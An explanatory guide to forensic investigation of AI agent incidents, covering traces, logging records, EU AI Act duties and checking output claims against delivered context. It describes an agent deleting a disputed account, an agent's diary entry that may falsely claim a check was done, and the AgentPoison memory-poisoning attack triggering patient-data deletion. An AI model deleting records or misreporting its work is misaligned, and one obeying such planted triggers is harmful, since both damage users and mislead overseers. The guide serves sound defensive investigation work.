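# Reconstructing why an AI agent took a harmful action: telling fabrication, transformation and suppression apart

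## What has to be explained after an agent causes harm

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act on computer systems as well as write text. Companies use agents to pay invoices, change bookings, edit code and clean up databases. When an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes the wrong record, an investigator has to work out what it did, what information it had, and where its output departed from that information. Much of this work involves comparing what the model received with what it wrote, to find content that it added without a source, changed or left out.

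### How an agent run works

A language model on its own only turns text into text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), software picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. A program around the model carries out actions such as opening a file or sending a payment, and determines what text the model receives at each step. That text must fit in the context window, which has a limited size. At each step, the model can draw only on the text in the window and on what training left in its weights.

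Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out old customer accounts. The program sends the model some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the request. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and gives its arguments: here, the file-reading tool and the name of a file. The program opens the file and adds its contents to the text for the next step. One entry is:

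> Account 4471. Closed 3 March. Keep until the refund dispute is settled.

The model then writes a working summary, in which this entry becomes "4471: closed 3 March, inactive". The program sends everything, including the summary, back to the model again. The model responds with a call to the deletion tool with 4471 as its argument. The program runs the call, which deletes the record, and the company loses the correspondence it needed for the dispute.

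That run had one file and two tool calls. Longer runs also bring in text through retrieval and memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the program searches a store of documents and inserts the best-matching passages into the model's input. Memory is text that the program saves from earlier runs and inserts into later ones. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, treats retrieval, memory, tools and the executing program as separate components, each with its own weaknesses. But the model receives all of the text as one body. If a long run outgrows the context window, the program also has to cut or condense earlier material. If the program had dropped the file after the summary, the words "closed 3 March, inactive" would have been the only description of 4471 left when the model produced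 the deletion call.

### Where the investigation fits in incident response

Security teams already have a routine for handling incidents. A common reference for it is SP 800-61r3 from the US standards institute NIST, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It divides the work into six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, understanding the organisation's risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response, from finding a possible attack to acting on it and restoring what it damaged. Lessons from every stage feed into an Improvement category within Identify.

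Explaining what an agent did falls under Incident Analysis, a category of the Respond function. People still speak of an "analysis phase" because the 2012 edition had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The 2025 edition replaced them but lets organisations use whichever life cycle suits them. The Coalition for Secure AI still arranges its workflow under the four old names.

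Under Incident Analysis, Nelson and colleagues ask investigators to establish the sequence of events and the assets involved in each, and to look for underlying or systemic root causes. They also ask investigators to record their own actions, preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect, and estimate the extent of the damage. For an agent run, the sequence of events is the trace, which is the ordered record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results.

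Reconstructing a harmful action takes the same work whichever department handles it, but it may be unclear which department should. The NIST definition of an incident covers an occurrence that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or one that violates or threatens to violate law or policy. The agent that deleted account 4471 had valid credentials and used a tool it was allowed to use. Whether the deletion qualifies depends on how the company wrote its policies, and a team that applies the definition strictly might pass the case to customer support. Microsoft writes on its security blog that older classifications centre on confidentiality, integrity and availability, that many AI harms fit none of these cleanly, and that triage staff who lack a better category file them under "other".

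Timing matters more than classification. Microsoft tells responders to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel, which is sound as long as stopping the harm doesn't destroy the evidence, as it easily can. For systems with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI's containment steps include resetting memory and purging conversation history, which is one reason it recommends making forensic copies first. *The AI Incident Runbook* (2026), from tianpan.co, similarly advises capturing the data before any rollback, data fix or prompt change. In the example, restoring the deleted record from a backup does little damage to the inquiry, but correcting the accounts file before copying it could destroy the text the investigator most needs.

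### Why an agent incident is not an ordinary software fault

To fix a conventional bug, an engineer repeats the input, watches the same failure, traces it through the code, patches the defect, and repeats the input to check the fix. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that traditional incident response depends on this deterministic behaviour, vulnerabilities that engineers can patch, and evidence in familiar places such as system logs and disk images.

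A language model can give different outputs for the same input, because software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model produces a mistaken deletion in one run out of twenty, an engineer who repeats the run twenty times still has about a 36% chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce the deletion therefore doesn't rule out the model as its source. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping the raw output from the original run, because running the model again may not reproduce it.

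The defect may also lie outside the model. If the clerk who kept the accounts file had forgotten to record the refund dispute, the summary would have been accurate and the deletion would have followed from the file. An investigator could study the model for weeks without finding the missing entry. A blogger at tianpan.co says harmful output often traces back to what the model was given rather than to something it invented. This is an observation, not a measured rate, but it is plausible, and work on deliberate attacks shows how much harm bad input can do.

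One such attack is AgentPoison, which the Coalition for Secure AI summarises as a case study. The researchers planted malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base, designed to be retrieved when a later request contained a trigger phrase. Across three agents, the planted records were retrieved at least 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded from end to end at least 63% of the time. In the health-records setting, the trigger led the agent to issue a delete command on patient data. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by no more than one percentage point, so routine testing would have shown little sign of the attack. These results show that an agent can act disastrously while following the material it was given, but they come from deliberate attacks and don't measure how often a document store is wrong by accident.

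Often there will be no single defect. Microsoft says that training data, fine-tuning choices, user context and retrieval inputs can combine to produce bad behaviour, and warns that an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one. That is a good reason to break the question "what went wrong?" into smaller ones before trying to answer it.

### Four questions to keep apart

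1. What did the agent do?
2. What text had the model received when it did it?
3. How does the model's output relate to that text?
4. What caused the action?

An investigator can answer the first question from logs. In the example, the logs would show a call to the deletion tool with 4471 as its argument, and a matching entry in the database's own log. The investigator needs both records, because a tool call is only a request until a system carries it out.

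The second question is about the delivered context, the exact text the model received at one step after the program had trimmed, filtered and assembled it. This text can differ from the company's files and from the search results, since the program may discard passages before the model receives them. If the line about the refund dispute never reached the model, the program caused its omission from the summary.

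Answering the third question requires comparing the output with the delivered context claim by claim. People can disagree about whether a paraphrase is fair, but they can check both texts. The first three questions can be answered by comparing records, without running the model again, though a missing log may make that impossible.

The trace shows that the summary dropped the refund dispute and that the agent then deleted the record, but it doesn't show that the omission caused the deletion. The whole file, including the line about the dispute, was still in the model's input when it produced the deletion call, so it might have produced the same call after a perfect summary. The standing instructions might have emphasised clearing out closed accounts so strongly that no note in a file would have made a difference. Reading the trace more closely cannot settle this. Investigators need to put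 the missing line back into the summary, run that step many times, and count whether deletions become rarer. A team that skips this experiment and assumes the omission was the cause may rewrite its summarising prompt and leave the real fault in the standing instructions.

### Fabrication, transformation and suppression

Three terms describe how an output can relate to its source material. Fabrication is a claim or value that the delivered context does not support and that could not have come from altering anything in it. The summary would contain a fabrication if it had added that the customer phoned to ask for deletion. Transformation restates source content in another form. It is faithful if the source still supports the result, as in "on hold during refund dispute", and distorting if it does not, as in "refund dispute settled", even though every word of that phrase is in the file. Suppression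 means that an output leaves out source content that could have changed the action, for whatever reason. The summary of account 4471 is an example.

Suppression in this sense implies no intent. The word is a little unfortunate, because in ordinary English it suggests that somebody hid something.

Neither the NIST nor the Coalition guidance treats fabrication, transformation or suppression as a standard incident category. The analysis outcomes in Nelson and colleagues cover events, root causes, evidence and magnitude, but not the relation between a text and its sources. The Coalition for Secure AI comes closer, listing "unexpected/harmful outputs" as an incident type and recommending a playbook for the hallucination of critical data. But all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, and its closing scope statement excludes hallucinations. It also uses the word "fabricated" for false treatment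 reasoning that an attacker plants in a medical agent's memory. A model that repeated such a record would not be fabricating in the sense defined above, because the false reasoning would be in its input.

Neither NIST nor the Coalition for Secure AI defines "fabrication" or "suppression", largely because the security literature is mostly about adversaries. The Coalition maps its cases to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. The techniques in ATLAS, such as data poisoning and prompt injection, describe what an attacker does to a system. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a non-profit that works on software security, likewise addresses practitioners who respond to security incidents, and it organises its diagnostic criteria by layer of the AI stack. However, the first case in its contents list is the Air Canada chatbot that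 misled a customer, a harm that needs no attacker. Nobody attacked the agent that deleted account 4471 either. An investigator who writes "fabrication" or "suppression" in a finding should define the word in that finding.

Day-to-day practice also has gaps in detecting fabrication. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, published by the software company Splunk in October 2026. Eighty-five percent called it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. Splunk sells monitoring tools and promotes them for AI agents (Splunk, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in showing a gap between those figures. The 58% is also self-reported, so the share who can reliably catch invented answers could well be lower.

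The question covered only invented answers. A reader can see an invented claim in the output and may come to doubt it, but if a line about a refund dispute is missing, the reader has nothing to doubt. In the Splunk survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not decided which team owns a misbehaving agent. 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke, while more than half have no way to measure whether those agents are right. Someone who gives the trace of account 4471 to another agent will get back a summary and will have to check whether it mentions the dispute.

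## The records an investigation needs

An investigator can follow the refund note in account 4471 from a file on a disk into the model's input, and then look for the point where it disappeared. The path in any agent run has six layers. The source store is the documents, databases and memory that the agent's material can come from. The retrieved set is what a search or tool returned from that store during the run, and the program draws on it to build the delivered context. The output is what the model wrote, the action is what the program did with it, and the effect is what changed in the outside system. Content can change at every boundary between layers, so each boundary needs its own record.

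### From the source store to the effect

Suppose the company also keeps a list of disputed accounts in a document store, and the agent searches that store before it deletes anything.

Search software usually searches an index that it built earlier by cutting the documents into passages. If someone adds 4471 to the dispute list on Monday and the software rebuilds its index on Sundays, a search on Wednesday returns the old list. Reindexing can also move the cuts, putting an account number and the heading "do not delete" in different passages. The software ranks passages by how well they match the query and returns only the top few, so a top-five result omits the passage ranked sixth. To see any of this afterwards, the investigator needs the query, the filters, the index version, and the identifier, version and rank of each passage returned.

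The program builds the model's input from the retrieved set, within a size limit. If the search returns five passages of 800 tokens each and the program reserves 2,000 tokens for search results, only two fit. A dispute list ranked third would be retrieved but never reach the model. Text that reached the model at step 3 can also be gone by step 9 if the program has condensed the earlier turns. Guardrails, which check text for things like personal data or signs of an attack, may mask an account number or drop a whole passage. A copy of the final request at every step shows what the model received after all these changes.

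To determine what the model itself contributed, an investigator compares the context delivered to the model with its output. The investigator needs the output exactly as the model produced it, because a guardrail may edit that text too, and a length limit may cut it off mid-sentence.

The program has to parse a tool call before running it. If the model writes account "00447" and the parser treats it as a number, the leading zeros are lost and the program acts on account 447. Programs also fill in default values for missing arguments and retry calls that time out, which can cause an invoice to be paid twice. The record has to include the call as the model wrote it, the arguments the program passed on, and the result that came back.

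The effect of an agent's call depends on the system that receives it. A deletion call might hide a record, remove it completely or fail halfway. The company in the example lost correspondence, although the call named only an account. A database rule that deletes linked letters along with their account would explain the loss, but it would not show up in the agent's trace. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends collecting logs from external components, such as web servers and databases, for this part of the reconstruction.

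### Why finding the document is not enough

If an investigator opens the document store after the deletion and finds 4471 on the dispute list, that doesn't show that the model ignored the entry, because the model may never have received it. The index may have been out of date, the passage may have ranked too low or been dropped because of the size limit, or the entry may have been added after the run.

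Running the search again can't establish what the original search returned, because the store, the index and the ranking software may all have changed since. Even if a log from the original run shows that the dispute list was retrieved, that proves only that the program had the list.

An investigator who compares the output only with the search results could also make the opposite mistake, reporting a fabrication when the model had copied its input correctly. A passage that no search returned may have reached the model through memory, an earlier turn or something the user pasted in.

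Companies that use a hosted model can log the requests they send, but some services trim or condense long conversations on their own servers. When that happens, the logged request differs slightly from the context the model received. If a service offers such features, the customer should record whether they were on.

### The minimum record

For each model call, the company should keep:

- the complete request, including the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions and the conversation so far;
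- the retrieved text, with the identifier and the version or hash of the document it came from;
- the raw output;
- every tool call in order, with its arguments and results;
- the exact model version and settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is) and the output limit;
- the identities of the user who made the request, the account whose credentials the program used, and anyone who approved the action;
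- timestamps, and an identifier shared by all the steps of the run.

An investigation needs the tool definitions, which are easy to overlook. The model receives each tool's description as text, so a description such as "removes inactive accounts safely" could influence a deletion as much as anything in the system prompt. An investigation also needs the exact model version. A provider may offer a model name that always points to its newest version, and a log containing only that name doesn't show which version was running when the agent acted.

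The complete request and the retrieval record overlap, but the company needs both to see what the model received and where it came from. If the output contains citations, the company must also preserve the link between each citation marker and the record it names.

### How two published lists compare

The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve attributes that AI systems should log. Eight belong in the minimum record: the timestamp, identity, prompt, completion, model version, retrieved documents, tool calls and trace identifier. The other four are token usage, latency, a confidence score and measures of drift (gradual change in a model's inputs or outputs). The Coalition includes these four mainly to help spot attacks and failures, but investigators can also use token usage to check whether the log is complete. If the logged prompt comes to about 3,000 tokens and the recorded count is 9,000,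 most of the delivered context is missing from the log.

The list is weaker on detail. It describes the prompt field as the "raw input text or structured request sent to the AI model", which a team could satisfy by logging only the user's words. The framework's forensics section calls for the system prompt, the user prompts and any other parameters, but a team that works only from the attribute table could easily fail to log the system prompt. The retrieved-documents field has no version or hash. The entries on tools cover arguments and error rates but not the results the tools returned.

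OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. It records each operation, such as a model call, as a timed record called a span. Its early conventions for generative AI covered little more than the model's name and two metrics, according to a history by the database company Greptime (2026). Version 1.37 introduced three fields, for system instructions, input messages and output messages. These fields replaced a scheme that recorded each message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to query. Later versions added tool definitions and call details, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval.

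These fields can hold most of what an investigator needs. An example in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* shows a question about the weather in Paris, the model's tool call and the tool's reply in order, with the same identifier on the call and the reply. But the document marks output messages and system instructions as "Opt-In", so logging software leaves them out unless someone switches them on. A company can follow the conventions and still find, after an incident, that its traces contain timings and token counts but no text.

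For retrieval, OpenTelemetry's attribute list includes the query text, and its example gives each retrieved document an identifier and a relevance score, such as "doc_123" with 0.95. The example has no version, hash or passage text, so if doc_123 were edited after the run, the investigator would read different text from what the agent retrieved. The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice sends readers to a separate repository for the maintained text. Greptime notes that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search under one name can miss records stored under the other.

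Neither the Coalition's attributes nor these OpenTelemetry fields mark the passages that a program retrieved and then dropped. To find them, the investigator has to compare the full retrieved text with the complete request.

### Keeping the evidence trustworthy

Responders should copy more than the logs before containment. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends preserving the state of the vector database (the index that holds passages as lists of numbers), keeping copies of the model's weights, maintaining a chain of custody and documenting each containment step. A company that rents its model can't copy the weights, so it has to rely on the exact version name and on the provider continuing to offer that version.

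The logs should go to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions for a set period. Hashes make tampering visible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. To protect a sequence of log entries, software can chain the hashes:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

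Here $r_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the entry before it, $\|$ means joining the two together, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But a person who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute the hashes from there on. The company therefore needs to keep a recent hash somewhere that person can't reach, such as with an outside timestamping service.

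A matching hash proves that a text hasn't changed since the software computed the hash. It doesn't prove that the text was true, that the model received it, or that the software logged every event. No one can recover a lost text from its hash, either. If a company keeps the hash of version 12 of the dispute list but deletes version 12 itself, it can test any copy it later finds, but until then it has nothing to compare the output with.

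A log that the agent can write to is weak evidence even when nobody suspects an attack. An agent told to free disk space might delete old logs. Some programs also have the model keep a diary of its steps. An entry such as "checked the dispute list, no match" is model output and can be fabricated, so the investigator has to check it against the tool calls. The surrounding program should write the log, using credentials that the agent's tools can't use, and send the entries to a different machine. The Coalition warns that attackers can also target the AI tools that investigators use to read logs, and suggests running those tools in an isolated environment.

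### Recording derivation with W3C PROV

A set of trustworthy logs still leaves the investigator to work out which text came from which. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, offers a vocabulary for recording these links. An entity is a thing with a fixed content, such as one version of a file. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a model call. PROV also uses the word "agent", but for any person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity. In a simplified form of its notation, part of the 4471 run looks like this:

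```
wasDerivedFrom(context_2, accounts_file_v12)
used(model_call_2, context_2)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, model_call_2)
```

The program that assembled the context can write the first line reliably, because it copied the file's text itself. It can also write the other two, which state that the model call had this context as input and produced this summary. Under PROV, those two lines don't establish that the summary derives from the context. Someone has to assert the derivation in a separate line, and that assertion is only as reliable as the comparison it is based on. If a program automatically adds a derivation link from every input document to every output, the resulting diagram won't show that the model copied one document and didn't use the other nine.

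PROV has no relation for something left out, either. The refund note was in `context_2` but not in `summary`, and the three lines above would be the same if the summary had included it. An investigator can use PROV to find the two texts to compare, but the company has to keep both texts.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for high-risk AI systems. These include AI for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services (Annex III), and AI that forms part of certain regulated products (Annex I). An agent that screens job applicants could count as high-risk, but one that tidies customer accounts normally would not.

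The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Act's current wording. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to retain the logs they control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

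These duties are less specific than the minimum record. Article 12 requires logging events relevant to purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. It specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, a provider might comply without storing any full prompts.

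Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents, which the Act defines to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a critical infrastructure disruption. Proper causal testing may take longer than two days, but a provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

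Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also bars it from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that wants to test whether rewriting the system prompt removes the fault would be wise to do so on a copy.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Under it, Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

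It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply, because the postponement doesn't name the chapter it belongs to. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the same month, but it predates the Omnibus. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead has reporting start on the same two postponed dates as the other duties. The bank's reading seems better in practice, because Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. But the law doesn't explicitly say this, so a provider that has a serious incident before December 2027 should take legal advice before deciding not to report it.

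The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain systems, chiefly those whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office can also order operators to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance.

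### How much to keep

Full logging creates security and privacy risks. A log of everything an agent reads is a second copy of the company's emails, contracts and customer records, often with weaker access controls than the originals. It may hold personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase. EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data, and it overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs where the two conflict.

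The storage needed to log every request grows quickly because the program sends the whole conversation again at each step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final request contains 100,000 tokens, but the 50 requests together contain 2.55 million. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 10 megabytes for one run, and 10 terabytes for a million runs. Since most of this text is repeated, the program can store each block once under its hash and record each request as an ordered list of hashes. This takes around 0.4 megabytes per run plus the lists, and the investigator can still rebuild every request exactly.

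Privacy problems are harder to solve technically. Masking personal data before it enters the log protects customers, but it can destroy evidence. If the log shows "Account [REDACTED]" in both the file and the deletion call, investigators can't tell whether the agent deleted the right account. Giving each account number its own code word throughout the log lets them compare the two, though the result usually still counts as personal data. Encrypting the log with tightly restricted keys keeps the exact text and limits who can read it. The Coalition for Secure AI advises deciding on retention when the system is designed, and accepts that limited resources may force companies to rotate old data out.

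How much to keep can sensibly depend on whether the agent can change anything. Runs in which it can pay, delete, send or publish justify keeping the complete record for as long as the harm might take to surface. A customer may raise a lost refund dispute eight months later, so six months of logs would be too short for the agent in the example. Runs that only read and answer often need less, unless people act on the answers.

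The table sets out what the company gives up with each record it decides not to keep.

| Missing record | Finding that the investigator can no longer make |
|---|---|
| Source document as it stood during the run | Whether an error began in the document |
| Search query, ranks and index version | Whether the search missed a passage or the program dropped it later |
| Delivered context | That the model fabricated a claim, or that it left out something it had received |
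| System prompt and tool definitions | Whether the company's own instructions supplied a claim or called for the action |
| Raw output | Whether the model or a later filter changed the text |
| Arguments as the program passed them on | Whether parsing changed a correct value into a wrong one |
| Tool results in order | Whether the model had a result before it acted |
| Model version and settings | Whether a replay (running the recorded step again) tests the system that caused the harm |
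| Identities | Who requested or approved the action, and under whose credentials it ran |
| Timestamps and run identifier | Which version of a document was current, and which steps belong together |
| The outside system's own log | Whether the action took effect, and how far the damage went |
| A hash or copy of the log outside the agent's reach | That nobody altered the other records afterwards |

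## Support: matching each claim to a source

An investigator who has the delivered context and the raw output can split the output into claims and check each one against that context. A claim is the smallest statement in an output that can be checked on its own. A source passage supports a claim when it states the claim or entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

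### A test for support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". In their running example, a short encyclopedia passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The passage supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it never mentions his age, because a reader can work it out from the two dates.

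Before applying the test, the reader has to rewrite the sentence so it makes sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" could be about anyone, so the reader uses the surrounding conversation to turn it into "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and tests that. The reader also has to work out what time the sentence refers to. If an agent notes during a run that an invoice is "ten days overdue", someone who reads the note a month later should still judge it as of the day of the run. If nobody can tell what a sentence refers to, the reader can't apply the test.

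To apply the test, Rashkin and colleagues first showed annotators the output without the source and asked whether they could understand it, because readers who have the source in front of them tend to fill gaps in the output with what they have just read. The annotators then saw the source and had to fail any output that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail.

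The test still leaves room for judgement. The agent in the running example summarised account 4471 as "closed 3 March, inactive". The file supports "inactive" if the word means that the customer no longer uses the account, but contradicts it if the word means that nothing is outstanding, because a refund dispute was open. Rashkin and colleagues gave every example to five annotators partly for this reason. An investigator usually works with fewer readers, and should write down which meaning of the word the finding depends on.

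### Truth, relevance and similarity

A claim can be true but unsupported. Suppose the summary had added that the disputed refund was for £80, and the investigator later found the same figure in the payments system. The file doesn't include an amount, so if nothing else in the context does either, the claim is unsupported, and the investigator still has to find out where the number in the summary came from.

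A claim can also be fully supported by its source and still be false. If a clerk typed "3 March" for an account that closed on 13 March, the summary that repeats "3 March" passes the test, and the error is in the file. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to a separate check. Investigators need to check it separately too, because correcting the file and changing the agent are different repairs.

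Passages that are relevant to a claim often don't support it. A policy allowing closed accounts to be deleted after 90 days is directly relevant to the decision about 4471, but it doesn't support a claim that 90 days have passed.

Similar wording is easy to mistake for support. "Keep until the refund dispute is settled" and "Delete, as the refund dispute is settled" share most of their words but give opposite instructions. Software that measures text similarity can rate them as a close match.

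### The matching procedure

Suppose the agent had ended its run with this report: "I deleted account 4471, which closed on 03/03. Its refund dispute was settled and the customer agreed to the deletion."

The investigator first splits the output into claims and rewrites each one to stand alone. The report contains four. Splitting can go wrong when one part of a sentence limits another. For example, cutting "Delete the account if the dispute is settled" at "if" creates an unconditional claim that someone should delete the account. Conditions, negations and words such as "probably" have to stay with the statement they qualify.

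The investigator next normalises names, dates, units and numbers, putting each into one form so that differences in format don't hide a match. "03/03" and "3 March" become the same date, and "£1,200" and "1200.00 GBP" the same amount. Some values can't be normalised with certainty. "04/03" is 4 March in Britain and 3 April in the United States, and "1200" in a payment system may mean 1,200 pounds or 1,200 pence. The investigator should keep both readings of such values and look for evidence of which one the system used. The original text must be kept alongside the normalised version, because the change of format may itself have caused the harm.

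The investigator then searches the whole delivered context up to the step that produced the output, including the system prompt, tool definitions, memory, earlier turns and retrieved documents. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this cutoff to agents that make transfers in a simulated bank. The bank's confirmation repeats the recipient's account number, but it arrives after the agent has submitted the number, so it can't be the number's source.

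A late step's context also contains text that the model wrote earlier. If a claim matches only the agent's own summary from five steps before, the investigator has to go back to that step and compare the summary with the context there, repeating this until they reach text from outside the model or find no match.

Finally, each claim gets a label and, where there is one, the passage behind it.

| Claim | Passage in the delivered context | Label |
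|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted account 4471 | The deletion tool's reply: "4471 deleted" | Supported |
| Account 4471 closed on 3 March | "Closed 3 March" | Supported |
| The refund dispute was settled | "Keep until the refund dispute is settled" | Contradicted |
| The customer agreed to the deletion | None | Not found |

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same labels for the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Annotators marked each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and supplementary sentences counted as faithful. The whole answer then received the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so one contradicted sentence made it unfaithful. An investigator should keep a separate label for each claim, because the harmful action may have depended on only one of them.

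If a search for a claim's source returns "not found", the investigator can conclude that the claim was fabricated only after ruling out an altered source and a gap in the records. Matching claims to sources also can't reveal an omission, because it starts from what the output contains.

### Literal matches and judgements of entailment

A program can search for account numbers, file paths, order references and email addresses by comparing characters, because these values have to be exact to work. Yun and colleagues use literal, case-sensitive matching and collect every earlier record that contains the value. In one of their cases, the agent sent money to UK12345678901234567890, and the only earlier external record containing that string was a bill it had read. If three records had contained it, the search would have returned all three, since the match gives no reason to prefer one.

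Normalising values before comparing them can create false matches. Stripping leading zeros makes "00447" and "447" look identical, and lower-casing file paths can make the paths of two different files on a Linux system identical. Searches for short values also need to match the whole value, or a search for 4471 will find 14471.

A literal match shows that a value occurs in a record but not what the value refers to, so the investigator also has to read the surrounding text. For example, if an agent pays a supplier's invoice into account 20417738, and that number appears in the context only as the company's own account, the number matches but the claim that it belongs to the supplier has no support.

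Checking most prose claims requires judging whether the source entails them. A string search can't show whether "on hold during refund dispute" follows from "keep until the refund dispute is settled". A person can usually tell in seconds with the two passages side by side, but finding the right passage in 100,000 tokens takes much longer, and an agent may write hundreds of claims in a run. Companies use automatic detectors to narrow the search.

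### How automatic detectors work

The detectors that need the least compute use embeddings. An embedding model turns text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and gives texts about similar things vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a similarity score, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts are unrelated.

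Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, built a tracing system for agents on this principle. It runs beside the agent, needs no access to the model's internals, and tries to link each output sentence to the stretch of input it came from. For an output sentence $s$ it searches each input document for the window of words $w$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\max_{u \in w}\cos(t,u)\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{length}(w)}$$

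The system matches each word $t$ in the sentence to its closest word $u$ in the window and averages the similarities, with a bonus for longer windows. It then compares the whole sentence with the best window from each document and picks the document with the highest similarity. It uses that similarity as the confidence and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. For one sentence in a recorded session, it attributed 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

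These percentages look more exact than they are. Hou and colleagues compared the system's confidence with how often it was right, and the average gap was about 0.45 for naming the kind of source and about 0.18 for the easier task of telling input from the model's own knowledge. Their hand-checked test material is 71 Chinese sentences, which they labelled with help from a language model. They then had three other models answer the same questions and scored the new answers against the labels for the old ones. The system's accuracy was 66% to 79%, but it's hard to know what these figures measure because the labels describe different sentences.

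Two of their other results are more useful to an investigator. A simpler version of the system, which compared each output sentence with every input sentence separately, attributed too much of the output to web pages. A page may have thousands of sentences and the user's prompt only two or three, so the highest score is likely to come from the page by chance. Any similarity search over a long context has the same problem. In the other test, the researchers replaced up to 75% of the words in a text with random ones, and the embedding similarity fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. They present this as a strength because the method has to cope with paraphrase, but it also means the score will barely change if a "not" is missing.

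Entailment classifiers test support more directly. They take a passage and a claim and estimate the probability that the passage entails the claim, and often the probabilities that it contradicts the claim or leaves it open. These three outcomes correspond to the labels in the table above. FActScore (2023), which breaks a text into atomic facts and verifies each one, helped establish the practice of checking small claims separately. MiniCheck and AlignScore, two commonly used detectors, judge whole sentences.

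Span-level detectors mark the exact words in an output that lack support. RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of answers from six language models in which people highlighted the unsupported words, contributed much to their development. Researchers could use it to train a model to label each token as supported or unsupported. This precision helps with an agent's records because a tool report may be correct except for one file name.

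A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the source, the output and an instruction to list whatever the source doesn't support. It needs no special training and can explain its answer, but the explanation can be wrong, and language models also make errors when they read agent logs.

### How often detectors are wrong

Three measures recur in the tests. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of unsupported content that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low.

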